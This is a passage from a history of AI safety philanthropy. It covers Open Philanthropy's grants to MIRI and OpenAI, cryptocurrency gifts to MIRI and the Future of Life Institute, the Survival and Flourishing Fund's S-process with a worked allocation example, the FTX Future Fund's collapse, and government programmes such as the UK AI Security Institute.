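
| Award | Sum | Period | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgement after the reviews |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very favourable new review, and less concern about signalling |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including money added that November | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |

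The four grants come to $14.6 million. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, and expected to require a much stronger case then. It made a grant sooner than that, which would cover about half of MIRI's budget, and Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Second, Open Philanthropy had by then made several other AI grants, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

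One review is weak evidence against the views of a dozen earlier reviewers, and Open Philanthropy admitted that most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. But it practised what it called "hits-based giving", which means accepting that many grants will achieve little in the hope that a few achieve an enormous amount. A funder taking this approach cares less about the average opinion than about whether a project has a real chance of being extremely valuable, and one well-qualified enthusiast can be good evidence of that. The risk is that a funder who consults enough experts will eventually find an enthusiast for almost any project. Hits-based giving also assumes a much wider spread of outcomes than Karnofsky's 2011 formula had allowed.

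The later increases had even less to do with MIRI's papers. In both 2019 and 2020 Open Philanthropy saw the basic case for and against MIRI much as before, but it had changed how it set the amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and outside advisers who read material from several organisations, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some for later. Each grant was the average of the votes, which let one keen member raise a grant above what most members wanted. If three members voted for $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, the charity would get $3 million.

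Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists research, a summer programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships among the planned uses of the money. MIRI (2020) announced the next grant as its largest to date. That grant and the second half of the 2019 award together came to $4.38 million a year, so MIRI expected to spend about $7.3 million a year, more than three times its 2016 budget.

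MIRI at first credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo had agreed to let Open Philanthropy allocate his gifts to causes that affect the long-term future, starting at around $5 million a year. Open Philanthropy abandoned the plan after Delo faced legal charges. It never received any money from him, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid the full amount of the grant, MIRI's biggest. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) still shows $6,243,750, the total without Delo's expected share. Totals based on the original announcements therefore credit Delo with a gift he never made and understate the couple's share.

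### Berkeley, Georgetown and the fellowships

MIRI was the most closely examined of Open Philanthropy's grantees, but it was never the main one. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy funded a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts the grant at $5.5 million, out of roughly $7.5 million Open Philanthropy had given to AI risk by then. Russell's centre received 11 times as much as MIRI.

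Unlike many of the Future of Life Institute's awards, the grant was large enough to hire researchers specifically to work on safety. Open Philanthropy later added $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it. It paid this money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers.

Open Philanthropy also funded students directly through fellowships. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) records about $2.3 million over five years for ten doctoral researchers in machine learning, or $46,000 each per year. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that even if the first projects proved useless, it would help to have more technically trained people thinking about the risks. The fellowships follow directly from that argument, and they gave Open Philanthropy a way to recruit people from mainstream machine learning, where MIRI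 had few contacts.

Other grants paid for work on policy. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguished the danger that AI systems would not reliably do what people want from the danger that governments and companies would react badly to powerful AI. Better algorithms might solve only the first problem. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University in Washington $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and other technologies for security policymakers. This was nearly four times the total of MIRI's four grants.

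Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites a precedent for funding policy research. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing the spread of its nuclear weapons, and the group's report became influential. The foundations could help because officials needed expert advice quickly. Officials facing a sudden advance in AI might need the same, and would find it easier to take advice from Georgetown than from MIRI, although the same couple funded both.

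### $30 million for OpenAI

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and other backers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. Its mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits as widely as possible. Most of its work went into making AI more capable, so it was not an AI safety organisation in the way MIRI was. It received far less than was pledged. OpenAI later said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

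OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for more alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

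Open Philanthropy expected people to ask why OpenAI should get so much more than groups devoted to safety. It answered that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only worked on reducing risk. With a seat on the board, Open Philanthropy would learn about the field and be able to respond to whatever happened. It also expected safety research inside a leading laboratory to make the subject more respectable elsewhere and create jobs for people who wanted to do it. Because OpenAI had other donors, it would not depend too heavily on Open Philanthropy.

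When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI, though it expected more to arise.

Personal ties made the grant harder to defend. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. But it had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it decided that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories most worth getting close to, though it also consulted other laboratories and safety groups. Disclosure alone was a much weaker safeguard than avoiding papers that Christiano might have worked on, as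 Open Philanthropy had done for a MIRI grant one-sixtieth the size.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the critic Ben Hoffman (2017) questioned what each side was getting. He argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, it must want something else, most obviously the blessing of a funder known for its concern about safety. He called this "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which fits the total of about $7.5 million five months earlier. But he was probably wrong if he thought OpenAI hardly needed the cash. The grant was small beside the $1 billion in pledges, but it was probably more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI actually received.

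Other critics accuse OpenAI of helping to start a race. DeepMind was already trying to build general AI, and a well-funded rival gave both laboratories a reason to hurry, because whichever paused for safety might fall behind. A safety funder's support could also reassure worried researchers, who might then spend their careers making AI more powerful. Karnofsky had himself warned in 2016 that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful AI might not take enough precautions.

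Karnofsky's defenders can reply that OpenAI already existed and would have carried on without him, so it was better to have someone on the board who cared about safety. This fairly answers the charge that the grant started the race, although $30 million may well have sped it up. But it is not enough to justify the grant, because Open Philanthropy itself said that the case depended on the partnership rather than on what the money would buy. The grant was therefore worthwhile only if Karnofsky changed what OpenAI did.

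Open Philanthropy planned to ask this question when it reviewed the grant. The public can't easily answer it, because a board member's influence lies mostly in private conversations and in decisions that were never made. Karnofsky held the seat for a few years and later described it as a chance to help with governance at a crucial early stage. In 2019, while he was on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise far more money than donors had given it. Open Philanthropy correctly forecast that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, which makes the lack of evidence about Open Philanthropy's influence more serious.

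### What other donors made of the grants

Donors often treat a careful funder's grant as a judgement of the charity, and Open Philanthropy set the size of its first MIRI grant with those donors in mind. They would have found the grant hard to interpret, because the two organisations emphasised different things. MIRI (2016) accurately reported that the $500,000 was its largest grant to date and that there was a strong chance of renewal. Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for the grant and expressed "strong reservations" about the research that donors would be paying for.

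During its fundraiser that autumn, MIRI listed the award among its big recent developments. One reader objected that the review was more damning than MIRI's staff had suggested, and an employee agreed that it was quite critical and was not an endorsement. Yet at least one donor gave to MIRI for the first time after reading the review. He partly agreed with it, but he liked MIRI's new emphasis on explaining its work and thought other opportunities in the field had changed.

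The committee warned donors against reading too much into its decisions. Open Philanthropy wrote that people sometimes seemed to think it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had, and that it was providing less oversight than it would like. A small donor who gave to MIRI in 2019 because they trusted Open Philanthropy's checks would therefore have been relying on less oversight than Open Philanthropy wanted to provide.

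Large grants also made it harder to say what a small gift added. The committee considered each group's room for more funding, so an extra $1,000 from the public might lead it to give MIRI $1,000 less. The donor would then in effect have funded another charity of Open Philanthropy's choosing. But in 2017 Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. If it kept strictly to that share, $1,000 from the public would allow another $1,000 from Open Philanthropy, in effect matching the gift. Open Philanthropy never promised to follow either rule exactly, so MIRI could not honestly tell donors which effect to expect.

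Small gifts also still helped MIRI meet the American tax rules on public support. If Good Ventures paid 60% of MIRI's income directly and small donors paid the rest, public support would be 42%, because Good Ventures' gifts would count only up to 2% of total income. If Good Ventures' share rose to about 69%, public support would fall below the one-third that the main test requires.

MIRI still had to raise money after the big grants. In 2016 Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would spend no more time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. By 2020 MIRI planned to spend about twice that. When it announced its record grant, MIRI also reported $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which was half of what it had expected from the Initiative. Open Philanthropy covered 60% of MIRI's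 budget, so MIRI had to raise about $2.9 million a year elsewhere, more than its entire budget when the first grant arrived.

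## 2017–2022: cryptocurrency donors, pooled funds and FTX

In spring 2021, two people gave MIRI almost seven times the $2.9 million a year it needed from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Both had made their money in cryptocurrencies, digital tokens that people own and trade over shared computer networks without a bank.

According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the larger gift came from an anonymous investor, who sent 3,001 tokens that carry votes in the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. MIRI agreed to spend no more than $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, which left about $5.6 million for 2025. Then on 12 May, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave 1,050 units of its currency, worth $4,378,159.

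Together these gifts came to just under $20 million, compared with $14.6 million from Open Philanthropy's four grants. Open Philanthropy had consulted a dozen reviewers before giving MIRI its first $500,000. MIRI called Buterin's gift a surprise, so he can't have involved its staff in a similar review.

Both donors had given to MIRI before. Buterin had given more than $1 million, some of it in MIRI's 2017 fundraiser, and the anonymous investor had given $1.01 million. MIRI's 2021 announcement dates the investor's earlier gift to 2017, but MIRI's list of top contributors dates it to 2018 and credits a different Ethereum investor with a large gift in 2017. Five of the twelve donors on that list are cryptocurrency investors or developers.

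LessWrong's readers were discussing Bitcoin by 2011, when a coin cost a few dollars, so it is unsurprising that some of the people who made fortunes from it knew MIRI's arguments. MIRI has not said how its anonymous donors found the organisation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described Buterin as a supporter of effective altruism.

MIRI sold the tokens when it received them, so a later collapse in their price would not have threatened its 2025 budget. Other groups that relied on cryptocurrency money in these years were less fortunate, and MIRI never received the money it had expected from Ben Delo.

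### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

Buterin's gift to FLI was more than a hundred times larger and much harder to turn into cash. In August 2020, someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" (a token that people trade largely as a joke). Ryoshi gave half the coins to Buterin and told buyers that the project would survive as long as Buterin did not sell.

In May 2021 Buterin started giving the coins away. Fortune (2021) reported that after he donated a tenth of the available coins to Covid relief in India, the price fell by 33%, cutting the coin's total market value by nearly $4 billion. FLI received tokens worth about $665 million on paper, roughly 1,400 times what it had spent in 2020. That value assumed FLI could sell at the current price, but large sales push the price down.

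FLI's tax returns, as summarised in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, give a rough idea of what the gift was really worth.

| Year | Contributions | Loss on selling assets | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | None | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $123.6 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $90.0 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
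| 2023 | $4.9 million | $0.3 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | None | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |

FLI lost about $214 million selling assets in 2021 and 2022. If all of these losses came from Buterin's tokens, his gift raised at most about $450 million, or two-thirds of its paper value. FLI's net assets fell by another $61 million in 2022 that its expenses and reported revenue don't explain. If its remaining investments lost that much value, the usable sum was closer to $390 million. At either figure, the gift was one of the largest anyone had made to a group concerned with AI risk.

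The most visible result was a $25 million grants programme that the Future of Life Institute announced in 2021. Its Shiba Inu Grants would pay for research and education projects, and its Vitalik Buterin Fellowships would support people from high school to postdoctoral level. A computer scientist with a new doctorate could receive a fellowship for three years at an institution of their choice. The programme covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

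But $25 million was only about 6% of what the gift raised. In 2022 FLI reported $379 million in expenses, with only about 0.5% of it going to salaries. With so small a payroll, FLI almost certainly transferred most of the money to another organisation rather than spending it on its own work.

FLI's later accounts support this. Its *Statements of Financial Position* show total assets of only $1.8 million at the end of 2023. According to an earlier version of its *Finances*, FLI raised just $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and covered the rest of its $17 million budget from an "endowment". Yet its tax return for that year shows $21.1 million in contributions. Most of that probably came from the endowment, which would mean a separate body holds it. A related organisation also paid FLI's president, Max Tegmark, $457,840 in 2024, while FLI itself paid him nothing.

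Charities often keep an endowment in a separate body for good legal and financial reasons, but this makes the money hard to follow. A donor who looked only at FLI's own balance sheet in 2023 would have thought it was almost out of money. The 2022 return also lists conflict-of-interest transactions. Charities have to disclose these, and the disclosure is not evidence of wrongdoing.

The gift's other drawback is that FLI no longer has to persuade anybody to fund it. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach, according to the current version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. A group that relied on yearly donations would have to defend that budget to its donors. FLI sees the endowment as a guarantee of independence. It takes no money from governments or companies trying to build general AI, and says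 Buterin has no part in its decisions. That addresses the worry about outside influence, but FLI's five directors, who include Jaan Tallinn, face very little outside scrutiny of how they use Buterin's gift.

The source of the money is also open to an ethical objection, because FLI raised its dollars by selling buyers a token that earns nothing and whose price was falling. FLI thanked "the Shiba Inu Community" for making the programme possible, although no one had consulted the community.

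### The Long-Term Future Fund and regranting

Buterin could send millions to groups he already knew, but a graduate student who needed six months' rent to try a research idea had little chance of meeting him. Such a request was also too small for Open Philanthropy, whose median AI safety grant was about $257,000. The Long-Term Future Fund existed to support such people, and its median AI safety grant was about $25,000.

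The Long-Term Future Fund collected donations from the public and from larger funders, and a few part-time managers chose the grants. It made 27 grants worth $1,650,795 in about the five months before April 2021, according to its *May 2021* (2021). It expected to get up to $220,000 of this back, and referred two more proposals, worth $120,000, to private funders. The managers thought they could spend $3–8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020.

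They didn't have that much, so they applied to Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for $1–1.5 million. By 2022 about 40% of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy and about half from direct donations. A small donor who gave to the fund to support projects outside Open Philanthropy's reach was therefore funding the same grants as Open Philanthropy. This need not be bad, since Open Philanthropy was in effect paying others to find grants its own staff would miss.

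Regranting takes this further by giving individuals their own budgets. In January 2022 Tallinn let the computer scientist Scott Aaronson direct $200,000 through SFF's new Speculation Grants programme. Readers of his blog had one week to suggest charities, in as little as one paragraph (Aaronson, 2022, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*). If he liked a charity, he would commit part of his budget to it, provided that it applied to SFF and no other "Speculator" funded it first. SFF restricted the money to registered charities in the United States and Britain, so he could not fund individuals or political advocacy.

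Aaronson planned not to fund work on AI risk because others at SFF already covered it. He was more interested in endangered species, neglected ideas about climate change and mathematics camps for gifted children. Tallinn had let someone with quite different priorities direct part of his fortune. Regranting is meant to allow this, but it is a drawback for a donor who cares mainly about AI.

The best argument for regranting is that regrantors can use knowledge that foundations lack. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, advises donors to give where they have local knowledge. If a project is obviously good, someone has probably funded it already, and other funders have often turned down the obvious candidates still looking for money. A donor who knows a talented person that no foundation has heard of avoids this problem. However, outsiders can't check such knowledge, and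 regrantors are more likely to see undiscovered talent in their friends than in strangers.

### How the S-process divides the money

Tallinn made most of his AI safety donations through SFF, which started making grants in 2019. Fortune (2020) cited an estimate that he was worth $900 million. He did not want to give a permanent staff lasting power over his money, so SFF recruits a new panel for each round instead of using programme officers, as foundations normally do. It combines the panel members' opinions using a system called the "S-process".

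1. Charities apply, and SFF appoints recommenders to judge them.
2. The recommenders skim the applications and choose which ones to study.
3. For each charity, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between.
4. The recommenders discuss the charities and revise their curves.
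5. Each funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each one direct another dollar.
6. Software simulates handing out the budget in small steps. At each step it picks the recommender the funder currently values most, then the charity that this recommender currently values most, taking into account what the charity has already received.
7. The funders examine the result, ask questions, adjust their curves and decide what to pay.

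The curves show marginal value, the good done by the next dollar rather than by the whole grant. Suppose one recommender has $100,000 to divide between two groups. For group A, the value of another dollar starts at 10 and falls evenly to 0 at $100,000. For group B, it starts at 6 and falls to 0 over the same range.

The first $40,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than 6. From that point the software divides the money so that the two values fall together. A's value falls faster with each dollar, so A gets $22,500 of the remaining $60,000 and B gets $37,500. A ends up with $62,500 in total. To check the answer, work out the next dollar's value for each group:

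A: 10 × (1 − 62,500/100,000) = 3.75

B: 6 × (1 − 37,500/100,000) = 3.75

Moving a dollar from one group to the other would now lose value, so this is the best division. The total good done is the combined area under the two curves up to the amount given to each group, or 612,500 units. Giving everything to A would produce 500,000 units, and an even split would produce 600,000, only 2% less than the best division. In this case, the software adds little once somebody has noticed that both groups deserve money.

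A badly drawn curve causes a larger loss. If the recommender mistakenly thought that A could use only $50,000, the software would give A about $38,500 and B about $61,500. Under the correct curves, this split produces about 566,000 units, a loss of 7.5%.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* (2020) describes a system that, with several recommenders, favours a charity with one keen backer over one that everyone merely likes. If one of three recommenders rates the first dollar for a group C at 9 and the others rate it at 0, averaging the scores would give C a 3. That is below the 3.75 where A and B stopped, so C would get nothing. Under the S-process, the recommender who rated C highly can fund it from their own share.

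This suits a field where experts disagree about what will help. But one person's mistake can also get through, and the only protection is the funder's opinion of that person. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, the funders set and adjusted a separate curve for deferring to each recommender, so they could give less weight to anyone whose reasoning they distrusted. Tallinn still has to decide whom to trust, but he can do so after hearing the recommenders argue.

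### What the recommenders reported

The S-process assumes that recommenders know how much good each dollar would do, but several have written that they lacked the time to find out. Mowshowitz, who served in 2021, 2024 and 2025, worked well beyond the required hours in the last two of those rounds and still had "no way to do a serious investigation" of every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb.

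Most of the money in SFF's 2021 round went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism. In the discussion of his report, Zvi worried this time that the movement had become political and biased towards insiders, though he also thought SFF had carried out its process unusually honestly. Rotating the panel cannot do much about insider bias if SFF recruits every panel from the same small community.

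A recommender named Zach made the most detailed criticism in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), written during that year's round. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but he found the compulsory parts alone took much longer. One task gave recommenders an hour to score 150–200 applications by how much they deserved investigation, or about 20 seconds each. He thought he had read no application in full because they were so long, and he said recommenders often used AI summaries instead.

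He also found that some recommenders' curves did not match their opinions. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. When Zach questioned this, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. A recommender who thought Zach might mean him said the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism. Charities could also ask for matching pledges, and Zach guessed that most of the panel did not understand how the software handled them.

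Because the panel changes, nobody is responsible for following a charity from one year to the next. Most recommenders have never made grants and lack information that a full-time grantmaker would have. Applicants wait five months for a decision, and their plans and finances may change in that time.

Ethan, who runs the organisation behind SFF, corrected several details. Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and did divide up the work. One of the worst software faults had affected three applications, and staff fixed it within a day. Applications had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year. He argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, and pointed out that Speculators had approved over $8 million in faster grants that April and May.

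These corrections make SFF look less careless, but they don't show that the recommenders had more time. Zach guessed that SFF's grants achieved more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget, and he thought SFF did substantially more good than harm. Neither estimate is based on measured results. Lightcone Commons, which uses the same basic method, plans four rounds a year and scheduled its first decisions for two months after its deadline.

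### The FTX Future Fund

While SFF was trying to spread decisions among many people, Sam Bankman-Fried, a much richer donor, was preparing to give away far more. He ran FTX, an exchange where customers bought and sold cryptocurrencies, and was the most famous example of "earning to give", which means trying to make a fortune to give away. Even Mowshowitz, who distrusted effective altruists' pursuit of money and power, was optimistic about him in 2021, because Bankman-Fried had earned his money quickly and "by being right".

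Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, in its first year to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on humanity's long-term future. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million. It took applications from the public and gave budgets to regrantors, while its own small staff chose the largest grants.

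The Future Fund had given about $20 million to AI safety projects by June and about $32 million by August. The Long-Term Future Fund had taken roughly six years to give $10 million to AI safety. The Future Fund's AI grants ranged from $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference to $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant. Lionel Levine of Cornell University received $1.5 million to study alignment theory, and AI Impacts received $250,000 for a survey on when AI would outperform people.

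The Future Fund's speed was valuable if the field was short of money and time. It also encouraged people to leave jobs, hire staff and sign leases because of a single donor's promise. That donor's wealth was largely his own company and tokens whose prices depended on confidence in it. Buterin's Shiba Inu coins had already shown that a paper valuation can be a poor guide to what a holding is worth, but FLI at least owned its coins, while many of the Future Fund's grantees had only a promise of money.

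In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them because it had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm use their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Grantees that had already received their money also risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover certain payments made in the 90 days before it filed, and transfers made in the previous two years if the company didn't receive fair value in return. A charity gives its donor nothing of financial value, so a grant is easy for the estate to challenge. Charities that had received money since mid-August were most at risk, and many had to return it.

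Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, made the largest settlement in effective altruism. It agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, all that it had received from the bankrupt companies in 2022. The estate also went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had received between May and September of that year.

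Some grantees thought they should return the money even if the law did not require it. The Alignment Research Center, a technical research group, had received $1.25 million and promised to return it because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Groups that had already spent their grants on salaries in good faith were in a harder position, because they would have had to repay the stolen money with gifts that other donors had made for research.

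### The damage and the replacement money

In August 2026, nearly four years after FTX collapsed, effective altruism was "still recovering", according to *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026). Dina writes that the scandal almost discredited the movement, that Vox accused it of enabling Bankman-Fried, and that reports of cult-like structures in some of its organisations made things worse. This is a journalist's judgement, and the article doesn't count the donors who stayed away. They would be hard to count because people who quietly decide not to give leave no record.

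Tallinn and Open Philanthropy both continued to fund AI safety after FTX collapsed, and another anonymous Ethereum investor joined MIRI's list of largest donors in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, although closely tied to effective altruism, planned to spend $8.4 million in 2024, six times its total for 2020. The collapse therefore doesn't seem to have driven away donors who found the arguments about AI convincing. It probably did more to deter the cautious outsiders whose approval makes a field respectable, because it gave them an easy reason to refuse.

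Existing funders could not replace the lost money immediately. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that FTX had left without funding. With its main rival gone, it had to cover more of the field alone, so it also paused most new commitments to work on AI, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism while it decided how much stricter to be about new grants.

Tallinn increased his giving. SFF spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, more than half of the $53 million it had given to the field since 2019. That figure includes Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that aimed to distribute $5 million in its first round, mostly from Tallinn. His giving that year roughly matched what the Future Fund had given AI safety in six months. Manifund, founded in 2023, took up regranting on a much smaller scale.

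Meanwhile, the number of groups asking for money had grown. In 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz struggled to find SFF applicants worth funding. When he returned in 2024, he saw "lots of great charitable giving opportunities" (*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*), and by 2025 many of the best applicants were coming to need more than SFF could give. FTX's money probably helped create some of this demand, since new projects still needed money for salaries after the Future Fund closed.

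## 2023–2025: public money, other foundations and disputes over donor influence

FTX's collapse in November 2022 left AI safety organisations relying heavily on Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot. Over the next three years, governments, older foundations and AI companies began to fund safety work too.

Campos and Schiff identify three events in the spring of 2023 that deepened public concern. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio for their work on deep learning, resigned from Google over the risks. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction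 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it.

The 2015 open letter had won signatures partly by leaving out extinction. The 2023 statement was about extinction, so an official who wanted to fund this kind of research could now cite signatories who were building the technology. Those signatories had an interest in making their products sound powerful, which weakens the statement as evidence of danger, but it still made the subject much safer to fund.

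But the statement cannot have started the first two programmes in the table, because they came before it.

| Programme | Announced | Money | Main recipients | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US National Science Foundation (NSF) | February 2023 | $10.9 million in the first awards | University researchers | Closed |
| UK taskforce, now the AI Security Institute | April 2023 | £100 million at first | Its own staff and technical partners | £60 million a year planned, plus a further £120 million |
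| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | Late 2023 | Over $10 million | Groups that test AI systems, and universities | Two cohorts of grants |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme | 2025 | $10 million | Academics | About $20 million expected for the year |
| Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | Researchers in eight countries | Closed, with a similar round unlikely in 2026 |

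### The National Science Foundation

NSF published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for research proposals, on 27 February 2023, with the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures on its cover. The planning probably began before ChatGPT's release three months earlier, since three months is very little time for a government agency to agree a joint programme with a private funder. Open Philanthropy had been paying for safety research at universities since 2016, and NSF had shown interest in the subject after the 2015 letter.

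Part of this money came from a private funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers. NSF announced the first awards that autumn, and ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reported that the $10.9 million went to 11 projects. That is an average of just under $1 million each, whereas many winners of Musk's 2015 programme received about $60,000 a year. If NSF spent all of Open Philanthropy's gift on these awards, the gift made up 46% of the money. The share was lower if NSF kept some for applicants who met the second deadline, in January 2024.

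The programme looked for ways to guarantee that systems that learn from data behave safely. One project used "distributional" reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole range of rewards an action might bring instead of only the average. This could help it avoid an action that usually brings a high reward but occasionally causes a disaster. Another used specifications, which are rules that programmers write in advance and the system must satisfy.

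A researcher could do either project without having any opinion about extinction. That let Open Philanthropy reach scientists who would never have applied to a charity like MIRI, but it also revived an old worry that academics would relabel research they already wanted to do. NSF has since archived the call.

### The British taskforce

On 24 April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge amounts of data and can do many tasks. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presents safety mainly as a way to persuade businesses and the public to use the technology. It says foundation models could triple national productivity growth, and that the taskforce would spend its money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services.

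Two months later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave the same £100 million figure but changed the emphasis, saying the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research". Hogarth, an investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race to build "God-like AI". By September he had renamed his team the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), he wrote that more capable systems could increase the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that a neutral body had to test these systems, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

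The government therefore set aside the money before the statement on extinction and changed its purpose around the time the statement appeared. Hinton's resignation and Hogarth's appointment fall in the same few months, so nobody can say which of these events mattered most. The people who wanted to fund safety only had to redirect a budget that ministers had already approved for economic growth, rather than win a new one from the Treasury.

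The taskforce drew on groups that private donors had built up. Its first partners included the Center for AI Safety, two small nonprofits called ARC Evals and Redwood Research, and the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank. It also worked with a cybersecurity company and a group studying how the public could help to govern technology. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one researcher who specialised in the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later his team had more than 50 years of combined experience, some of it gained at Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

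Open Philanthropy had funded all three. This supports Karnofsky's 2016 case for training people early, since the taskforce could hardly have recruited so quickly if donors had waited until the danger was obvious.

Public money came with stricter controls than most donors impose. A senior civil servant was responsible for the taskforce's spending, the Treasury's ordinary limits applied, and ministers had to answer for it in Parliament.

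The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from ADS, a trade association for the defence and aerospace industries, explains that the new name reflected a focus on crime and national security. The change probably made the institute's budget easier to defend, because few politicians campaign against security spending.

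The increase came late in 2026. DSIT (2025), the science department that houses the Institute, had planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2030, which inflation would erode. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million, a 50% increase on the £240 million planned for those four years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the decision with security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers could also justify the money by pointing to events two days before the announcement, when governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

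Most of the wider package will not go to AI safety organisations. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security, but almost £300 million of that is for biosecurity and cyber defence.

### The Alignment Project

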